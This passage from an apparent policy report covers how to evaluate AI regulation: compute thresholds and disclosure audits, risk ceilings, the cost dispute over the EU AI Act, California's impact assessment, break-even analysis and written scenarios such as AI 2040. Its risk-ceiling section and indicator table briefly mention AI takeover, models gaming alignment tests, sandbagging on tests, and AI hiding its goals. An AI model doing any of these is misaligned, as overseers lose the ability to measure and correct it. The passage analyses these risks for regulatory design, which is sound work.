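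Companies can also game a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that a company could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate training data with an existing model, then 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a new model on that data. The total of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold but the training run alone doesn't, so a rule has to state whether generating the data counts.

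The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, advises policymakers to choose a threshold by starting with a quantity that fits the purpose of the rule. Revenue or staff numbers may be suitable if they want to spare start-ups, while tests of dangerous capabilities are a better fit if they want to prevent misuse. Policymakers should then consider when the quantity can be determined, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

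| Quantity | When it becomes known | How easy it is to measure | Whether outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Fairly easy, apart from the accounting ambiguities | Possibly, by monitoring data centres |
| Results of risk tests | After development | Hard, because experts disagree about which tests to trust | Yes, if they can repeat the tests |
| Number of users and kind of use | After release | Hard, especially for models that anyone can download | Partly, by monitoring the market |

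None of these measures is good in every respect. Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using training compute alone and suggest that it may work best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. They also advise against general measures of company size, such as staff numbers, because small companies can build influential models. Under the EU AI Act, regulators can already consider other criteria, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below the compute threshold.

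### Verified compute disclosure

A cap on research needs an indicator for the whole company, and training compute describes only one model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among different uses, and that outside auditors check the reports.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could log every job on its chips. Each entry would include who started the job, the type of chip and how many hours it ran. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data, and any AI agent that launched the job. For customers' requests, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the exchange was later used for training. The company would also keep the transcript unless an agreement with the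 customer forbade storing it.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit. The conversion rate can change research's share of the total. Suppose a company uses 100,000 hours on old chips for customers and 50,000 hours on new chips for research. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 50% of the total. If it counts as three, research takes 60%. The proposal would make companies publish their conversion rates, so that others could spot a rate chosen to produce a convenient result.

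Next, AI systems and people would classify each job. Any job that helps make models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for systems that watch for misuse and 4% for other research. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so the total capabilities share is 66%.

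Other research is 4% of all the company's computing power, but about 6% of its research computing power (4 / 68). The second figure matches the safety share that Anthropic reported for its own research, although the two sources may define safety differently. An evaluator who compared the 4% with Anthropic's 6% would wrongly infer a difference in effort, because the two percentages have different denominators.

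Lifland says auditors need to check that the computing power they can see really goes to the uses the company claims, and that the company isn't using more that is hidden from them. The second check matters even for rules that don't mention compute, because a company could break a waiting period by using unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks that describes, for example, 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 10% of the computing power in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, compared with about 45% of the time if the figure were 2%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

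Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, almost a third more. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company at 20% from one at 66%, but not to enforce a cap to the nearest percentage point. The 6% figure is also an estimate for a system that companies have not yet built, and the proposal's blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* by Larsen and Dean (2026), expresses little confidence in any particular detail.

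Auditing can't settle what counts as capabilities research. AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety with capabilities, and that regulators will struggle to tell them apart because companies know far more about the work than they do. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can match each project's real effect. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss a capabilities project, and they are willing to ignore work that uses very little computing power.

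Counting safety projects that have commercial benefits towards a cap on capabilities research makes sense, because mislabelled capabilities research would defeat the cap's purpose. But the resulting figures are a poor measure of how much safety research a company does, and the rule gives the company a reason to drop those projects, because they use up its allowance. For safety research, AI Futures Project proposes requiring publication instead. A company that did capabilities research with its safety allocation would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. However, companies may avoid safety experiments on their best models if publishing the code would reveal how the models were built.

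### Estimated risk as an indicator

Computing power and capability are both indirect measures of danger, so some researchers would rather limit the danger itself. The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month. Assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the ceiling.

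The 1% comes from an illustration with three frontier companies. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or 58%, leaving a total risk of 42%. The 75% risk at full speed corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month.

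A monthly ceiling doesn't determine the total, though. If regulation extended the period from 18 months to 30, the same 1% ceiling would allow a total of about 60%, and the ceiling would have to fall to roughly 0.6% to keep the total near 40%. The group calls the 1% level enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

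This indicator rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient design would get no credit under a compute cap, but its estimated risk would fall. However, the estimate depends on the assessors' judgement. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 4%. Their simple average is 1.7%, so the company exceeds the limit. If the government gave the most worried assessor a weight of only 10% and divided the rest equally, the average would be 0.85% and the company would meet it.

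Experience can't easily show which assessor was right. A company with a true risk of catastrophe of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a company at 3% has a 69% chance. A year without catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that a company is below the ceiling. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught models to game them.

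Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that assessments without firm principles, combined with strong pressure to continue, would lead to the approval of dangerous models. Assessors could also favour some companies over others. And if they looked only at the danger of deploying a model, they would miss the risk that someone steals the methods behind it. Westover still wants governments to use risk assessments as part of a broader judgement. That seems the right role for now, because wide disagreement among assessors is useful to a regulator, and averaging their assessments into a legal limit would hide it.

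### Indicators for a research compute cap

The table below applies these indicators to a 20% cap on one company's capabilities research. The company starts with Dean and Larsen's example split and 100 units of computing power, which grow to 200 within a year. The predicted customer share comes from their version of the split after a cap. The other figures are invented to show how specific a prediction has to be before anyone can check it.

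The rows are most useful together. If the reported research share falls to 20% while the capability index keeps rising at its old rate, either the company is hiding or mislabelling research, or better methods are making up for the lost computing power. Auditors could investigate the first possibility, and the second would mean the cap is too loose. The predicted range for incidents includes no change, so a year of incident reports could not show whether the cap had worked.

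| Indicator | Without the cap | With the cap | When it moves | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: computing power for capabilities research after a year | 132 units | 40 units | Within weeks | Company and its cloud providers | Pay an outside firm to run experiments |
| Compliance: capabilities share in audited reports | 66% | 20% or less | First report | Company and auditor | Label capabilities research as safety work |
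| Capability: yearly gain on a composite index | 12 points | 5 to 9 points | Six months or more | Company for internal models, anyone for released ones | Train models to do badly on tests |
| Capability: time for task length to double | 4 months | 5 to 8 months | Six months or more | Company and outside testers | Give testers a weaker version |
| Harm: serious incidents reported per year | 40 | 25 to 45 | A year or more | Company, users and victims | Leave incidents unreported |
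| Side effect: share of computing power serving customers | 19% | About 51% | Within weeks | Company and auditor | Count internal use as customer use |
| Side effect: share of computing power outside the law's reach | 15% | 15% to 20% | One to two years | Data centre owners | Blame the cap for moves already planned |
| Side effect: customers' wait between major models | 5 months | 6 to 9 months | About a year | Public | Present small updates as major models |
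| Side effect: market concentration score | 2,000 | 1,900 to 2,300 | Years | Companies and market analysts | Argue for a broader definition of the market |

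## Estimating costs and benefits

A predicted change in computing power or incident reports doesn't show whether a measure is worth adopting. To judge that, officials doing a regulatory impact assessment convert as many effects as they can into money. They multiply the number of firms or products each option would affect by the estimated spending required for each one, then compare the total with the benefits. They also work out who would pay, and someone outside the department checks the result.

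### From options to a total cost

In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, officials compared five options.

| Option | Maximum compliance cost in 2025 | Cost of verifying compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion, depending on uptake | None |
| Separate rules for particular uses of AI | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
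| Duties for high-risk systems, plus voluntary codes of conduct for others | €100 million to €3 billion | Slightly above €100 million |
| Duties for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose the fourth. Its cost figures came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside researchers had prepared. The researchers used the Standard Cost Model, a common method in which analysts list the tasks a duty creates, estimate how many minutes each takes and multiply that time by an hourly wage. For example, they estimated that giving users the required information would take 6,800 minutes per system, which costs €3,627 at €32 an hour.

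With extra staff and purchases, the five sets of duties came to:

| Duty | Cost per AI system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of €170,000, the assumed cost of developing an average system. This total depends heavily on the wage. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 was too low for AI specialists, and doubling the wage would add about €11,000 per system.

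Commission officials estimated a much lower cost. They left out robustness and accuracy, because a company has to make its product work anyway, and they treated human oversight as a cost to the system's users. That left about €10,800. They then assumed that companies would do roughly a third of the remaining work without a law, which lowered the estimate to between €6,000 and €7,000. Analysts call this adjustment the business-as-usual factor.

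To estimate the total cost, the officials rounded the cost per system to 4–5% of development spending and applied that rate to €65 billion, the upper forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025. This gave about €3 billion if the law covered every system. They expected it to cover 5% to 15% of systems, which gave €100 million to €500 million. That share was a judgement, since legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

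### Who pays, and who checks the figures

A firm with one high-risk system that needed outside certification would pay €9,000 to €14,500 in total, including €3,000 to €7,500 for a document review. That total is 5–8% of the €174,000 in value that the average small or medium-sized European firm adds each year, but at most about 0.02% of the €71.6 million that the average large one adds. The Commission planned free advice and testing facilities for smaller firms but conceded that these would not fully offset the cost.

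Users would also pay. Officials estimate that human oversight costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needs it, but they leave it out of their total. Over five years, a single user could spend €25,000 to €40,000, several times what the developer spends on complying.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's draft assessments, rejected the first version in December 2020. It objected that the options described legal forms with little detail on content, that it was unclear how large the costs for regulated systems would be, and that nobody had explained what success would look like. The Board approved the second version in March 2021, after substantial changes to the options. But it still found the cost levels poorly justified, and asked officials to explain where and why their figures differed from those in the supporting study.

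### The €31 billion dispute

Four months later, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. CEPS, a Brussels research institute that had led the supporting study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the study's 17% to all investment in AI.

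The study's own yearly projections show how much each assumption matters. These are the totals for 2021 to 2025, using the higher forecast of AI investment:

| Assumption | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Every AI system bears the full €29,277 | €31.3 billion |
| Every system is covered, but companies already do some of the work | €24.2 billion |
| Companies already do some of the work, and only 10% of systems are high-risk | €2.4 billion |

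Allowing for existing practice lowers the total by 23%. Restricting the duties to high-risk systems then lowers it by 90%, so the high-risk share accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange with Commission officials that Tech Monitor reported, arguing that the sectors the Act calls high-risk make up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS replied that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors, such as education systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. Even if Mueller's 35% were right, the five-year cost would be €8.5 billion with the business-as-usual factor and €11 billion without it.

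But the 10% was also an assumption, and the study described the true proportion as unknown. The 10% figure now looks low, because the trial classifications described earlier put at least 18% of companies' systems in the high-risk class under the draft rules, and about a quarter of start-ups under the final ones. A share of 25% would give a total of about €6 billion, well above the study's and far below Mueller's.

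The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, a company's documented procedures for designing and checking its products. The study estimated that setting one up and getting a first product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left out this cost because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating an average, but a start-up without such a system would pay at least 27 times the official estimate of €6,000 to €7,000.

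Mueller also argued from the business-as-usual factor that the law seems less necessary if companies already do what it requires. Commission officials answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Both are partly right. An estimate should apply the factor to benefits as well as costs, because work that companies would do anyway is neither a cost nor a benefit of the law.

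The figure remained in use after the dispute. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* uses it in the title and also cites a newer estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE.

### California's rules on automated decisions

In August 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency assessed a package of rules that included duties for businesses using automated decision-making technology, such as software that helps choose whom to hire. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) did the economic analysis in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. According to the agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), the package would affect about 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year, or roughly $67,000 each. Cybersecurity audits made up $2 billion of that and the automated decision rules $835 million.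 Those rules would then cost $125 million to $250 million a year.

The agency considered weaker and stricter versions. A weaker rule on automated decisions would have cost about a fifth less in the first year. The stricter package would have raised the total first-year cost to $6.4 billion. Officials rejected it as no more effective, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they lacked the information to estimate its extra benefits.

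The economists counted one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime. They expected it to save businesses $1.5 billion in 2027, rising about 52% a year to $66 billion in 2036. The savings average almost $19 billion a year over the ten years, and the final year accounts for more than a third of the total. The savings come from the audits and risk assessments, so the totals don't show that the automated decision rules were expected to cost $835 million and had no quantified benefit.

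In its review, the California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but asked the agency to identify the revenue baseline behind its tax projections. In a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) concluded that the rules would cause a substantial net loss. It argued that the economists had set pay rates too low, left out businesses in other states that sell to Californians, and overstated cybercrime losses because of an arithmetic error.

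In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. Among other changes, it removed references to artificial intelligence from the part on automated decisions (Foley & Lardner, *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency's ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The agency attributed the fall to the narrower scope, so we can't use it to judge whether the first estimate was accurate.

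The projected benefits, however, rose. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* puts them at $282 billion over ten years, while the first assessment implied about $190 billion. It would be odd for a narrower rule to prevent more crime. The increase may come from a later ten-year window. At 52% annual growth, starting a year later would add about $99 billion. If so, the growth assumption affects the result more than anything in the rules.

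### Benefits without a price

In the AI Act assessment, officials marked fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", and greater trust as "not directly quantifiable". California's agency likewise found no reliable way to quantify stronger privacy or less discrimination. The California Department of Finance (2019) noted that an earlier assessment of privacy rules omitted long-term benefits to competition for the same reason. Such gaps are normal because companies can produce invoices for lawyers and auditors, but nobody records whom a rule saved from an unfair rejection. Rights also have no market price, and the most severe events are too rare for anyone to calculate how often they happen.

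Legislators may treat a benefit as zero if no one has estimated it. An evaluator can count benefits in non-monetary units, such as wrongful rejections avoided, or use surveys to estimate what people would pay for a protection. An evaluator can also calculate how large the missing benefit would have to be to equal the cost, so that legislators can judge whether the protection is worth that much. California has about 39 million residents, so its original rules on automated decisions would break even if the average resident valued them at $21 in the first year and $3 to $6 a year after that.

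### Break-even analysis

The same approach works for catastrophes. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent an event that would cost $50 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the event by at least

$200 million / $50 billion = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

Nobody needs to know the exact probability to do this sum, but the probability limits what the rule can achieve.

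| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.3% | Impossible: the rule cannot pay through this event alone |

An evaluator then has to argue that the rule could remove that much of the risk. This is usually the hardest part, and break-even analysis doesn't help with it.

Using a single figure for the loss can also be misleading. An event that costs $10 billion nine times out of ten and $410 billion the tenth time has an average cost of $50 billion, and most of that average comes from the rare case. An evaluator who overlooked the rare case would put the loss at $10 billion and require a reduction of 2 percentage points, five times what is needed.

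Other effects can raise or lower the threshold. If the rule also delays products worth $300 million a year to the public, its total cost is $500 million and it has to lower the probability by one percentage point. If it instead prevents $80 million a year in ordinary fraud, a reduction of 0.24 points is enough. If a quarter of the risk it removes reappears in countries outside the law's reach, it has to remove 0.53 points at home to achieve a net reduction of 0.4.

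The formula treats a guaranteed loss of $200 million a year as equal to a 0.4% chance each year of losing $50 billion, though most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance. It also leaves out who pays and who is protected. Any dollar value for human extinction in the denominator would be arbitrary. A rule that passes the test may still be a poor choice if a cheaper one would remove the same risk.

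### Carpenter's proposal for pricing AI catastrophes

Insurers could give evaluators better figures for the loss. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy a procedure it uses for terrorism.

After the attacks of September 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. In 2002 Congress passed a law that requires certain insurers to offer cover and has the government pay most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call". Treasury officials write a detailed account of one imaginary attack, and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant lines of insurance have had to take part since 2017. A separate company combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

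In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected, and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then estimate property damage, business losses and disability claims, and calculate how much they and the government would each pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced modelled losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

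An AI version would supply the loss estimate for a break-even calculation. For an event that would cause $240 billion in losses, a rule costing $200 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,200. Officials could also ask insurers to price the same event with and without a measure. Suppose requiring backup systems would cut the losses from a cloud attack from $40 billion to $15 billion. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the requirement is worth $250 million a year even though it prevents no attacks.

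The exercise would not supply the probability, because the Treasury asks insurers what a given attack would cost without asking them to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes, unlike a bomb in one city, might be global and might set off one another. They answer that an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would do the kinds of damage that insurers already estimate for other causes. This is convincing for those events but much less so for a loss of control over AI, for which insurers have no comparable claims. *Dark Speculation* (2025), an earlier paper by Carpenter, acknowledges that the approach "cannot eliminate deep ambiguity".

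They also expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears, because insurers are used to staking their own money on their estimates. That incentive is weaker where insurers have stopped offering cover, since an insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies loses nothing if its estimate is wrong. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks. Publishing the spread of the estimates as well as the total would at least show any disagreement. The experiment seems worth trying, since it would cost only a few million dollars a year.

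### How accurate past estimates were

Researchers in other fields have compared predicted costs with actual ones. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) did so for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. Their estimates of cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were much more accurate, and were too high about as often as too low. The totals were too high mainly because regulators misjudged the baseline or expected fuller compliance than they got, so the rules had less effect than predicted.

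Regulators usually overestimate costs, but it is risky to assume that a rule will therefore be better value than predicted. If fewer firms comply than expected, both costs and benefits shrink. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the US Office of Management and Budget compared predicted and later ratios of benefits to costs for 47 federal rules. The predicted ratio was within about 25% of the later one for 11 rules, too favourable for 22 and too unfavourable for 14. These rules may not be typical, because someone had chosen to study them afterwards.

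For AI, these findings suggest working harder on counting the systems a rule will cover than on refining the cost of each. In the AI Act dispute, the share of systems assumed to be high-risk changed the estimated total cost tenfold, while doubling the hourly wage would have raised the cost per system by just over a third. Harrington and colleagues also found that regulators consistently overestimated unit costs when a rule used economic incentives and left firms free to find cheaper methods. AI developers may find such savings quickly, especially if AI tools take over the paperwork. But the record comes from rules with frequent, visible effects, so it is of little help in estimating the benefits of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

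A similar check on AI rules will take years, partly because the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It also requires a forecast to compare with the results. Voss (2022), a critique of the AI Act assessment, points out that the Commission's assessment of the GDPR, its data protection law, calculated what businesses would save from having one set of rules across Europe but not what they would spend on compliance. Commission officials later cited a survey which found that 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year, but there was no official forecast to compare this with.

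## Testing a measure against written scenarios

A cost-benefit estimate usually assumes one expected course of events. A rule for AI may have to work in a very different future, so evaluators also test measures against written scenarios. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* distinguishes scenario planning, which means exploring a range of futures and preparing for each, from scenario scrutiny, which means writing an account of what would happen under one proposal. A ministry doing scenario planning might write five accounts of 2030 and ask which of its policies make sense in each. To scrutinise a waiting period, it would write a month-by-month account of what companies do once the waiting period is law.

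### Scenario planning

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the planning procedure in unusual detail. The office, which advises British ministers, made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. Staff compared every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative, and staff wrote a full account of each.

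The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth factor and scores each factor from 1 to 5. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a measure and work out what it would change. The table does this for a research compute cap on the leading American companies. The last column contains the kind of first guesses an official might bring to a workshop.

| Scenario | The world by 2030 | Likely effect of a research compute cap |
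|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows after 2028, and defences contain most harms | Holds back research with little danger left to reduce |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but many developers compete and misuse spreads | Small, because much of the harm comes from models that anyone can download |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, and allies share safety standards | Some extra time, if other countries adopt similar caps |
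| Transformation Economy | AI is mostly safe but displaces many office workers | Delays job losses and medical advances alike |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its goals, with China close behind the United States | Acts on the main danger, but may give China the lead |

The case for the cap therefore depends heavily on the likelihood of Take-Off, which the office deliberately does not estimate. The office also warns that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. An official testing a rule on AI use, such as a ban in hospitals, would need to add a scenario in which very capable AI exists but few organisations adopt it.

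### Scrutinising one proposal

In scenario scrutiny, an evaluator writes a scenario that starts from the present, has the measure take effect on a stated date, and describes what each actor does next. At each step, the evaluator asks whether any actor could serve their own interests better by acting differently. The AI Futures Project describes this as asking whether the world is in equilibrium.

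Suppose a 90-day waiting period takes effect on 1 April 2027 and runs from the last change to a model's weights. In the first draft of the evaluator's half-page scenario, a company finishes a model on 10 May, waits, and starts using it for AI research on 8 August. In the second draft, the company spends the 90 days building better software around the model without changing its weights, so by August the model is much more useful for research than it was in May. The bill allows this, which is a loophole. In June, a foreign rival releases a comparable model, and the company asks the regulator for an exemption. The evaluator checks the bill and finds that it lacks a clause on exemptions.

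Some proposals fail before anyone can write a scenario because they are too vague. The AI Futures Project's example is a call for "democratic, multinational" development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Its supporters may not know who would vote on what. Other proposals rest on a poor analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but retraining won't help for long if AI can soon do the new jobs too. Others set a goal without saying what to do after reaching it. If the United States reaches AGI a year before China, it still has to decide how to use that year.

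The group found an inconsistency in its own work this way. In a story it was writing, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would need technology to verify that both sides were complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed what they thought governments should do now.

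Its example about liability shows a measure missing the main problem. Liability law makes developers pay for harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 forecast, an American company uses an AI system to speed up its research 50-fold without knowing whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. A liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some risky public releases, but it would do little to change this choice, because a company that expects either to win the race or to lose control of AI altogether has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

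That conclusion depends on the scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still exist afterwards and liability may work well. Supporters of liability can also say they meant it as only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. For a modest measure, it suggests imagining a future in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it.

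The equilibrium question has its own weakness, because leaders also act out of pride, habit or ignorance. A reader of the group's essay gave erratic American tariffs and export controls as examples. The group says a scenario can include such behaviour as long as the writer explains it.

The AI Futures Project also lists drawbacks of the method. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can get stuck on details that don't matter. Readers also can't easily see how confident the writers are, because stating probabilities makes for awkward fiction. Writers may become more confident just because they have written something concrete, even if they skipped over the parts they didn't understand. The group thinks the biggest risk is anchoring, which means relying too much on one story. A story with twelve events, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, has only a 28% chance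 of happening as written. People also tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and a detailed scenario makes its events easy to picture.

### *AI 2040*, a scenario for a whole plan

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is AI Futures Project's most ambitious use of written scenarios. It presents a recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the writers chose to have the United States make good decisions, while every other country follows its own incentives and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits it.

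In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

- Plan D: race to superintelligence as fast as possible.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months for safety, while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B: slow down at home and hold China back through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A: agree with China on a slowdown that both sides can verify.
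- Plan S: shut down development.

The group recommends Plan A, in which the two governments would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and track down existing ones. New research and training would take place in data centres where foreign inspectors could watch, and the results would be public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be transparent about everything except their models' weights. Publishing the research would help more companies and countries catch up, which the group wants because it fears a monopoly.

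Several parts of the plan came from asking what would happen next. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described what could follow if the agreement collapsed after a few years, when the world might have 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so 100 times would make it roughly ten times as fast. The new race would therefore be far more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped. To guard against this, the writers gave both governments switches that could destroy the new data centres. In case the switches failed, they suggested building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

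Alexander reports that the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

The story's detail let critics find gaps that a bare call for "joint regulation" would have hidden. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators think it's fine, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying each other's data centres, and doubts that either government would sign on those terms. One of the writers replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better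 than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either government would sign.

The same critique identifies an incentive that the writers neglected. Plan A promises some AI users that nobody will keep records of their conversations, but has no way to make governments honour that promise. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain would bargain for their own advantage, and that Canada and Mongolia are more than convenient locations.

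According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained of "selective optimism" and found it hard to tell which events the writers recommended and which they had included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed to a supplement that separates them. That helps, but few readers open supplements, so an evaluator using a scenario to argue for a measure should mark the difference in the story itself. Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the plan would still be worthwhile if governments carried it out partially or badly. A single scenario in which the plan succeeds can't establish that, so an evaluator would also need scenarios in which, for example, inspectors find only 80% of the chips.

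In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. Kokotajlo has since reconsidered this order, telling Lawfare that serious domestic regulation might be easier to achieve first and would make a deal more likely. That makes domestic proposals such as a research compute cap look more useful than the scenario suggests.

### A European set with ten endings

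*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios without recommending one. The scenarios are based mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each has two endings.

The researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that were relevant to decisions and fairly independent of each other. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. They then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out scenarios in which the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race but AI does not greatly speed up AI research, which alone eliminates 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

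Two endings of the Plateau scenario show how a government could use the set. In one, in December 2027, a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In 2028 governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but nobody can recall the existing copies. An evaluator could move the ban to early 2027, when it might still prevent the release. In the other ending, progress stalls and open models keep AI cheap, so an early ban would do harm without preventing a disaster. The two endings share one story until mid-2027, so a government deciding in early 2027 couldn't know which one it was heading for.

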